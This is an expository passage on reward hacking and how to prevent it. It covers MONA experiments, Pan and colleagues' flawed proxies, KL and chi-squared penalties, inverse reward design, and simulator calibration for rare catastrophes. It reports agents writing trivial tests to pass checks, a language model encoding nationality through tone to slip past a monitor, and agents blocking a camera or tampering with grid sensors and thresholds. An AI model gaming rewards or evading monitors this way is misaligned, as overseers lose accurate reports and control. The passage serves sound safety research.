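In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The ordinary agent earned a high reward in training but scored poorly on hidden tests, where the MONA agent did better despite earning less in training.

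The second environment concerned loans. The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time, so the best possible score without nationality was 0.4 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1). The ordinary agent scored more than that, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to signal nationality by describing the same finances in a warmer or colder tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent stayed at about 0.4, and the swap made no difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were similar, so the monitor's penalty probably did little to cause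 the hidden signals.

The third environment was a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect two rewards. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box. As the researchers lengthened the optimisation horizon, the agent blocked the camera more often. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. MONA also stopped an agent that started out blocking the camera from doing so, which means it can remove such tricks as well as prevent agents from discovering them.

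In a fourth environment, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions. The bidders tried several ways of colluding but settled on honest bidding, as they did under MONA. The successful tests used two-step tasks and a toy grid, and none included a rare catastrophe. They demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often such hacks occur in practice.

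The source of the approval is critical. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each episode and used its result as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to influence the fixed copy through the tone of the summary. For a grid, running a simulator forward for a year and using the simulated return as approval would restore the long horizon, along with any tampering that the simulator makes possible.

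MONA also limits what an agent can learn. If the overseer's approval equals the true value of the resulting state under the best policy, MONA finds that policy, but no real overseer knows this value. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can't learn a plan whose merit the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a mistake. They advised against training the agents of early 2025 with MONA, because they considered those agents too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify the lost capability. They recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a safety property is so important that even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable, and where nobody trusts the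 monitor to catch them all. A controller that could black out a region may well fall under this exception.

### Choosing between a long horizon and an overseer

The choice of horizon depends mainly on what the agent can do. A controller that can only choose between lean and full reserves has no sensor to tamper with, so a long horizon is safe in this respect and includes the delayed blackout in the return. The coding agent that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine can rewrite the grid's software and its tests, which gives it many ways to set up a later reward. A short horizon is better for such an agent, provided someone can foresee the main harms.

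An agent that learns from outcomes over a long horizon can discover common harms that no overseer has thought of, which is an argument against relying on this condition. It is much less able to discover rare ones. On the real grid, 10,000 lean days lead to one blackout on average, and the agent would have to trace it back to a decision made a year earlier. In a simulator, transformers fail only if the builders have modelled their failure, and builders who know about it can also tell the overseer. A long horizon still has an advantage when known parts interact in ways that nobody predicted. Engineers can study such cases in a simulator and correct the overseer's forecasts by hand, without feeding simulated returns directly into the approval.

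Overseers, including automated ones, also have limited foresight. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that every language model it tested became less accurate when it had to plan three steps ahead instead of one. The benchmark measures how well models choose actions, not how well they forecast harm, but it gives little reason to expect that a language model could foresee damage 365 steps away without help from engineers.

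Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version with an intermediate horizon, which counts the rewards of the next M steps and relies on approval after that. A longer horizon doesn't always improve the result. In a small problem they construct, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. In the camera task, a middle range of horizons was useful because succeeding honestly took fewer steps than the trick.

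In the grid this range is very narrow. Suppose the controller plans a fixed number of days ahead without discounting, replans every morning, and gets no approval from an overseer. If the plan covers 365 days or fewer, the controller runs lean because the damage falls after the plan ends. If the plan covers 376 days or more, the controller tampers with the sensor by recalibrating it on the first day. It keeps full reserves without tampering only if the plan covers between 366 and 374 days. A designer could find those nine values only by knowing both how long the damage takes to appear and how much reward the controller loses by tampering. A designer who knows that much about the damage can instead subtract the expected 5 units from the reward on the day of the decision.

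## Testing whether the reward measures what is wanted

A reward with the right penalty and horizon can still measure the wrong thing. The checks by Knox and colleagues catch some of these errors before training. Others appear only after training, when the agent finds behaviour that the designer never considered. The written reward is then only a proxy for the true reward, which is what the designer wants. An agent hacks the reward when its behaviour scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

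Suppose the grid controller keeps full reserves but can also change the protective thresholds, the sensor readings at which equipment disconnects itself. With the original thresholds, a protective shutdown cuts off one district on one day in 20. Loosening them reduces this to one day in 100, but 1% of storms then cause a general blackout. A shutdown causes a loss of 10 units and a blackout a loss of 50,000. The proxy subtracts 10 units for every recorded outage, whatever its size.

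| Thresholds | Proxy reward per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| original | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| loosened | −0.10 | −5.10 |

The proxy is exactly right as long as the thresholds stay fixed, so it goes wrong only for an agent that can move them.

### Nine flawed proxies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied how reward hacking depends on the agent's capability. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on these proxies and scored the agents by the true reward.

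In the traffic task, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID task, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent tightens, loosens or maintains social distancing each day, and it sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose task, it doses insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river.

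The proxies have three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights, like the grid proxy that counts a blackout the same as any other outage. A proxy with an ontological error measures a different quantity from the one people care about, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period.

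| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty for acceleration too small | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | penalty for lane changes too small | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed instead of commute time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
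| COVID | health cost too small | misweighting | no | no |
| COVID | political cost left out | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | weight on smooth movement too small | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | added penalty for shooting | ontological | no | no |
| Glucose | health risk instead of monetary cost | ontological | yes | no |

These results come mainly from varying the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. In the highway task with speed as the proxy, cars controlled by small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Cars controlled by networks above a certain size stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations. This abrupt change, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, was hard to predict from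 the trend among smaller networks.

Three sources of capability other than network size also affected the true reward. Longer training on a Riverraid proxy first raised the true reward and later lowered it. Finer control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More COVID testing, which gives the agent better information, slightly reduced the true reward. A designer who tests only larger networks can therefore miss a failure that comes from better sensors or longer training.

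Some of these failures depend on which reward is called the true one. In the COVID task, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their policy counts as bad because restrictions without visible infections are politically damaging. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The "true" reward was monetary cost, and at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. Later researchers used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

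Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would have missed most of the failures. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs of each policy, and it was usually strongly positive, even for policies that hacked the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards learned from human preferences. It splits such a reward into true and spurious parts and constructs a case in which the reward looks predictive in training but optimising it lowers the true rate of acceptance.

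The experiments are old and used small networks. None of the tasks was built around a rare catastrophe, so a few runs were enough to show a drop in true reward. In the grid, a 1,000-day run with loosened thresholds would probably contain no blackout, and the true reward would then seem to improve along with the proxy.

### Detecting a hacked policy without the true reward

Operators often can't observe the true reward, so Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could work without it. The detector is given a trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. It runs the unknown policy, compares that policy's actions at regular intervals with those the trusted policy would have taken in the same situations, and computes a score from the differences.

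The table shows how often each detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger both measure the distance between probability distributions.

| Task and error | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
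| Merge, ontological | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task, and an operator wouldn't know beforehand which detector suits a new task. The samples were also tiny. The first row covers ten policies, seven of them problematic, so 81% means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues add that an agent trained with a detector in its objective will optimise against the detector as well.

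Researchers have since found reward hacking in language models, including the multi-step kind that MONA is meant to prevent. Others have proved how much a proxy must specify to be safe, identified when a standard safeguard fails, and tested better safeguards on Pan and colleagues' tasks.

### How much a safe reward must specify

The utility could respond to the loosened thresholds by forbidding changes to them. The agent might then have outages logged as planned maintenance, and the utility would have to forbid that too. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any failure they know about, but argue that there are too many possible failures to patch in advance. They give conditions under which this can be proved.

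In the model, an outcome o is a whole course of events, and the true reward r* is consequentialist, meaning that it depends only on the outcome. The theorem does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating human operators. The designer writes a proxy reward r̂ once, in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

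They define catastrophe by two baselines, much like those in their severity scale. Contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's wishes. For a coding agent on a power grid, this is the value of the grid as people now run it, because an agent that acted at random would rarely get a software change accepted and so would do little harm. Primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result when a fully capable agent optimises a reward function that carries no information about people's wishes. They expect V̄ to be near zero, because a capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal may leave little that people value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V† between the two baselines.

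The theorem concerns the information that the proxy carries about the true reward, measured in bits. If the agent's expected performance reaches V†, this information is at least

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right],\qquad q=\bar V+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma$$

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the uninformed goal, and p is the attainability of the easiest outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed.

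The bracketed term measures how hard it is to single out a good outcome among the many poor ones. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If each one has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy has to rank about a million good outcomes correctly for one of them, on average, to be attainable.

With V† = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. An attainability of one in a million then requires at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, and one in a billion requires 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one course of events for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of them. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured p or q for a real system.

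### What a critic can deny

The most important assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one course of events is bad gives the agent no information about any other. This is false for a power grid, where the single statement "general blackouts are bad" applies to an enormous number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues answer with a second theorem, which divides outcomes into groups whose members have the same reward and redefines p as the attainability of a group. They argue that p may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. A critic can reply that the groups people care about are broad. If "a year without a general blackout" is such a group, a capable agent can bring it about in nearly every environment, so p is close to 1 and the bound in the example falls from millions of bits to about 4.

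The theorem also assumes that people's wishes are independent of which outcomes an agent could bring about. Those wishes can still depend on what happens by default, so doing nothing can have a high value. But people form their wishes in the world they live in, and many of those wishes are for achievable things.

Other premises describe an extreme agent that knows its environment perfectly, optimises without error and never receives a corrected reward. Designers usually stop training early and then freeze the policy, and Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of systems trained this way to future work. The premise that V̄ is near zero also rests on examples. It is doubtful for a controller that can only choose between lean and full reserves, since such a controller would leave most of the world as it was even if it pursued an arbitrary goal. It is more plausible for an agent that can rewrite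 the grid's software, and the theorem is most relevant to such agents.

### Limiting capability

If great competence causes the harm, limiting it should help. Marklund and colleagues model this with a penalty for moving away from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The agent chooses the mixture of policies P that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

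The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to P₀, and as λ grows the agent approaches the unrestricted optimiser.

A theorem called Goldilocks' law states that, however few bits the designer can convey, some combination of a proxy and positive optimisation pressure gives an expected value above V₀. It requires only that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others, which makes even a faint hint useful. The theorem is a reason to try limited optimisation, but it doesn't identify the right pressure, guarantee that a particular proxy will work or give the size of the gain. The designer has to find the pressure by experiment.

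### When a penalty for straying fails

Companies that train language models on human preferences commonly subtract a penalty from the learned reward. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference policy, which is the model before this stage of training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, that is, if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

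A policy can earn a high average proxy reward from a few enormous errors in that reward. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy except that it raises the probability of errors above t to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 units to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for two kinds of error.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ | KL if it is e^(−x) |
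|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the agent can make the penalty arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and larger errors. With the exponential tail, the penalty stays near 10. An agent facing heavy-tailed errors can therefore obtain unlimited proxy reward with a policy almost identical to the reference policy. If the true reward has a light tail, such a policy barely improves it.

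"Catastrophic" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere, because it means only that the policy ends up no better than the reference, which may be harmless. But the same arithmetic applies to real disasters. Suppose the trusted controller switches off a vital protection on one day in a million, a new controller does so on one day in 10,000, and a blackout follows each time. The expected loss rises from 0.05 to 5 units a day, but the daily KL divergence is only 0.00036. A modest KL penalty would therefore increase very little when blackouts became a hundred times more frequent.

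To check for heavy-tailed errors in rewards, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because one plot contained an outlier. A search for inputs with extreme rewards also found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13.

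The search found no clear case of the condition, but it covered only two models and a tiny part of the possible inputs. It also measured the tails of the reward itself, which only suggest what the tails of the error look like.

Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can then rise without limit as the penalty weakens, but their proof also requires the error to be independent of the true reward, which it probably isn't in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that heavily optimising small reward models lowers true quality, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this mismatch arises because the error depends on quality. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among mediocre outcomes, so mediocre outcomes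 get the highest scores.

A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. This is risky if the true losses are heavy-tailed, because a cap hides the size of the worst ones, as clipping did with the blackout penalty.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) looked for a better way to keep an agent near a base policy that people already accept. They define a usable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition gives the designer a threshold, the base policy's true reward, and excludes proxies unrelated to the goal.

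Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let Δ be the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be the correlation. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of divergence. It compares how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action there. For r = 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at χ² = 1 must gain at least 0.5 in true reward. For the same proxy gain at χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base.

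This method differs from the usual penalty in two ways. Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when the new policy does things that the base policy almost never did. For the controller that switches off a protection, it is about 0.0098 a day, 27 times the KL divergence. The method also compares the situations the policies reach rather than their choices in each situation. In the glucose task, slightly smaller insulin doses change each choice only a little, but over time they take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

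Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including three of those from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
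| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The new penalty prevented hacking in all three tasks. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, so the results make every penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice. According to the theorem, the strength should be proportional to √(1 − r²), but the designer has to know r to calculate this.

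Rare catastrophes make r very hard to estimate. Suppose the base policy runs lean reserves on one day in 100, and the proxy counts only the money saved. Then 1,000 days of records have a 99.9% chance of containing no blackout. In such records the proxy and the true reward are identical, so r appears to be 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero. The actual correlation is slightly negative, about −0.008, so this proxy fails the definition. If the base policy never runs lean, the penalty for doing so is infinite. The agent is then safe from this error, but it can't run lean reserves even if they would be better.

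### Treating the written reward as evidence

The agent can also allow for mistakes in the reward itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the probability that a designer whose true weights are w* writes the weights w̃ is

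$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

where φ̃ is the average total of each feature when an agent follows w̃ in the training environment, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible true reward.

Suppose the grid's designer developed the reward in a simulator with fixed thresholds and gave "thresholds loosened" a weight of zero. Any other weight would have produced the same behaviour in that simulator, so the zero is not evidence that loosening is harmless. An agent that plans for the worst plausible weight leaves the thresholds unchanged.

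Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for dirt, grass and a target, but the test maps also contained 5% lava. Agents that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while agents that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it. The second approach worked even when the agent had no sensor for lava and saw only raw measurements. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

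The method has several limits. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unfamiliar things that would be beneficial. The set of possible rewards has to include one close to the true reward, and the experiments used only linear rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to solve a planning problem during inference, which is slow in a complex environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method assumes it is known which rewards the designer chose from and how an agent turns a reward into behaviour.

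If the thresholds could be moved in the designer's simulator but blackouts were too rare for one to occur during testing, the designer may have approved the reward only because they never saw one. The method would still treat that approval as informed and infer that the designer accepts the risk of a blackout.

Follow-up work gathers more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines them into one estimate. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) uses likely causes of the error, such as a user's false beliefs about the agent, to choose questions that reveal what the user meant. Either method could help with the thresholds if someone includes an environment or a question about them.

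### Correcting the reward during training

Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to a reward fixed in advance, and they suggest avoiding it by updating the reward. The designer can watch the agent and comment, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from the environment what people want. This works well for an exploit that happens often and does little harm each time. When the cars stop on the ramp, for example, the designer sees the queue and changes the reward that afternoon.

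If the agent loosens the thresholds, the designer sees fewer shutdowns and no sign of a problem until the first blackout, which may take decades. If that blackout does permanent damage, it is too late to correct the reward. An agent that plans with a model of the world can also work out an exploit without trying it first, so the designer may see no failed attempts during training. Updates to the reward prevent such a catastrophe only if they respond to the agent's plans and to early signs of trouble. For example, engineers could review every change to the thresholds before the agent makes it.

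### Raising the pressure in stages

To test a proxy reward, the designer can write a separate measure of the true reward before training and keep it out of the training objective. This measure should include undesirable effects that the proxy leaves out, even if they are slow or expensive to assess. The designer then trains a weak agent, scores it on both measures, and repeats this with slightly more optimisation each time. If the proxy score rises while the true score falls, the designer stops and returns to the last policy before that decline.

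For the grid, the true measure has to estimate the blackout risk, not just add up the losses in a test record. It could do this, for example, in a simulator with extra storms and weights that correct for them. Suppose each stage of training loosens the thresholds further, and the chance that a storm causes a blackout is zero in the first two stages, 0.01% in the third and 1% in the fourth.

| Stage | Proxy per day | True reward in a record without blackouts | True reward including blackout risk |
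|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −5.10 |

The last column shows that stage 3 is the best of the four, but a designer who relies on the third column would choose stage 4. With the extra storms, 10,000 simulated days are enough to reveal the drop of nearly 5 units at stage 4, which sampling error could otherwise hide.

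The steps should be small, because the traffic agents' behavior changed abruptly. Even a small step can cross a threshold, so the test has to be run in a simulator. The designer should also vary network size, training time, sensor quality and precision of control separately, since changing each of them lowered the true reward in some task. The agent must be unable to alter the test, unlike Marklund and colleagues' coding agent, which rewrites the simulator. If the designer uses the true measure to choose among hundreds of policies, that measure becomes a target too, so a final check needs cases that were not used to make the choice.

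A passing result holds only for the policy and the level of optimisation that the designer tested. If the operators install better sensors or let the controller keep learning on the real grid, they have to repeat the test.

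## Building a simulator that contains the catastrophe

Engineers normally fit a simulator to records, which contain few or no examples of a rare catastrophe. In the original grid example, a blackout carries a penalty of 50,000 units and strikes on the day of the storm. Suppose the utility has run lean reserves for ten years. If a storm brings down a lean grid with probability 1%, the chance of no blackout in those years is 69%. If the probability is only 0.1%, the chance is 96%. A record without blackouts is only 1.4 times as likely under the lower figure, so it barely helps engineers tell the two apart. But the best policy depends on which is correct. At 0.1%, a lean day loses 0.5 units on average and saves 1, so a controller trained in a simulator that uses this figure learns to run lean.

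The usual fitting method makes this worse. It picks the value that makes the records most probable, which is zero if the records contain no blackout. The same ten years include 3,650 days of demand and fuel use, so the simulator may predict an ordinary day very well. A builder who judges it by its average error will be satisfied, because 99 days in 100 have no storm.

### Modelling how the catastrophe happens

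Builders can get more out of the records by modelling the steps that lead to a blackout. Suppose one storm in five knocks out a main line. One time in five, the extra load then knocks out a second line. The grid can still save itself by automatically cutting off a few districts, but with lean reserves this fails one time in four. The chance of a blackout in a storm is then

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\times\tfrac{1}{5}\times\tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{1}{100}$$

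About 36 storms occur in ten years. The grid loses a first line in about seven of them and a second in one or two. The records therefore contain some evidence about the first two steps, even if no blackout occurred.

The last step needs evidence from elsewhere. Suppose engineers test the automatic cut-off every month in fair weather and find that it fails one time in 40. Using that figure in the chain gives a risk of 0.1% per storm, which makes lean reserves look best. But the figure is too low, because the cut-off fails more often in a storm, after two lines have failed, than on a calm day. Forty tests under storm conditions would produce about ten failures, which is far stronger evidence than ten quiet years.

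A chain of events missing from a simulator is harder to notice than a wrong number. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and went on driving. A driving simulator that ends each episode at impact has the same gap, because a car trained in it never has to decide what to do after a collision. Builders can look for such gaps by working backwards from each harm they fear, asking at every step whether the controller's choices could make it more likely.

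### Near misses and expert judgement

Records from safer operation can also show what would have happened under riskier operation. If lean reserves are half the size of full ones, any storm that used more than half of the full reserves would have brought down a lean grid. Fifty years of full reserves include about 180 storms. If the lean grid's risk is 1% per storm, the chance that none of them used more than half of the full reserves is 16%, and if the risk is 0.1%, it is 83%. A record without such near misses is about five times as likely under the lower figure, and the utility can collect this evidence without a blackout. This assumes that the grid of 50 years ago resembles today's and that someone recorded how much reserve each storm used. In driving, even near misses are scarce, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues list near-failure driving data among the kinds that developers cannot easily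 expand.

Where the records are insufficient, the builders have to ask experts. Suppose the experts start out thinking that a risk of 1% per storm and a risk of 0.1% are equally likely. After ten quiet years with lean reserves, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the 1% figure from 50% to 42%. The average risk is then about 0.48% per storm, well above the break-even value of 0.2%, so the controller should keep full reserves. An expert who gave the 1% figure only a 10% chance at the start would end at 7%, with an average risk of 0.17%, and would choose lean reserves. With the same ten years of data, the choice therefore depends on the experts' prior opinion.

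Few engineers have seen enough blackouts to judge their frequency directly, so it helps to ask experts about steps they have seen, such as how often a second line fails after the first, and let the simulator multiply the probabilities. The builders should also write down which numbers are opinions, so that others can vary them.

### PandemicSimulator: an epidemic in a town of 1,000

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco et al., 2020) describes PandemicSimulator, a policy simulator that AI researchers and epidemiologists built together. It simulates every person in a small town hour by hour. Each person has an age, a health risk and a routine that takes them between home, work or school, shops and a hair salon. Each type of location has its own rates of contact between workers and visitors.

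A healthy person can catch the virus from each infectious contact k with a probability a_k, which varies from carrier to carrier. The chance of catching it on a given day is

$$P=1-\prod_{t=0}^{23}\;\prod_{k\in C(t)}(1-a_k)$$

where C(t) is the set of infectious people the person meets in hour t. With the average value of 0.03, ten such contacts in a day give a 26% chance of infection. The infected person may then develop symptoms, need hospital care, recover or die, with probabilities that depend on age and health risk.

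The learning agent is the government. It doesn't see the true number of infections, only imperfect test results and hospital figures. Each day it can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, which runs from stage 0 (none) to stage 4, at which schools, offices, shops other than grocers, and hair salons close. With n people in critical condition and a hospital capacity of C = 10, the daily reward is

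$$r=-0.4\,\max\!\left(\frac{n-C}{C},\,0\right)-0.1\left(\frac{\text{stage}}{4}\right)^{1.5}-0.02\,|\text{change in stage}|$$

Each patient above hospital capacity lowers the reward by 0.04 a day and the strictest stage of restrictions lowers it by 0.1, so a day at that stage is penalized as much as two and a half patients above capacity. The reward doesn't include deaths, and critical patients don't lower it as long as the hospital has room for them. Kompella and colleagues call the scale for restrictions arbitrary and say that real policymakers would substitute actual economic costs.

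#### How they calibrated it

Kompella and colleagues took most of the disease parameters from published studies and fitted some hospital figures to admissions and discharges in Austin, Texas. They used their "best guess" for the contact rates in every type of location, the testing rates, and the effect of better hygiene. Epidemiologists vetted these values.

To match the course of a real outbreak, they adjusted only the average infectiousness of a carrier. They chose Sweden's outbreak because its restrictions were light. They tried values between 0.01 and 0.03 and kept 0.03, at which simulated deaths peaked after about 30 days, as deaths had in Sweden. Because 0.03 is the top of the range they searched, a higher value might have fitted as well or better.

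Many different simulator settings could match one date. More contact in schools and less in offices could produce a peak on the same day, but closing schools would then do more good. The date also does little to constrain the height of the peak, which determines whether the hospital overflows. Kompella and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration that calibration is possible. They insist that anyone using the simulator for real decisions must first work with local experts to calibrate it to their community.

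#### What the learned policy did

The agent trained for about a million steps, in episodes of 120 simulated days. The main baseline was the best hand-written rule, which imposes stage 4 once ten people are infected, holds it for 30 days and then relaxes by one stage every ten days. In 30 test runs, the learned policy did better on every measure that Kompella and colleagues compared. It adapted to the state of the epidemic and paused at stage 2, with schools still closed, to keep a second wave down. It also switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4 around day 40. Limiting it to one decision every three days reduced the switching and still worked well, while weekly decisions lowered the reward slightly. The policy also worked in a town of 10,000.

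All these tests used the same disease parameters. Kompella and colleagues examined how faster spread or fewer contacts changes an epidemic, but they report no test of the learned policy under those changes. The policy's success therefore shows that the agent learned the simulator well, but it is weaker evidence of how well the policy would cope if the virus spread faster than it did in Sweden.

An overwhelmed hospital is also a common event in this simulator. Without restrictions, everybody catches the virus, infections peak around day 25, and critical cases far exceed hospital capacity. The agent therefore has plenty of examples of the disaster to learn from, right from the start. The simulator leaves out rarer developments. No vaccine arrives, survival rates never change, and the virus doesn't mutate. People obey the rules in 99% of hours, however long a lockdown lasts. The episode ends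 at day 120, so it excludes any later harm. Pan and colleagues later built their epidemic task on this simulator and changed the reward, but even with a better reward, an agent cannot learn about developments that the simulator leaves out.

### Training in many versions of the simulator

Instead of choosing one value for each doubtful parameter, the builders can train the policy in many versions of the simulator with different values. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring whatever can be measured and varying the rest. If ξ stands for a set of parameters, p(ξ) for the probability of drawing it, and J(π; ξ) for the expected return of policy π in that version, training looks for

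$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\,[\,J(\pi;\xi)\,]$$

Roboticists call this domain randomisation. The average over versions can still hide a few in which the policy fails badly. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, therefore trained on the worst share ε of the results, which is CVaR applied across simulators. In each round, their algorithm

1. draws 240 sets of parameters and runs the current policy once in each version;
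2. finds the return that separates the worst share ε of the runs from the rest;
3. discards the better runs and improves the policy using only the worst.

Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, because the agent received mostly punishment before it had found anything that worked. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

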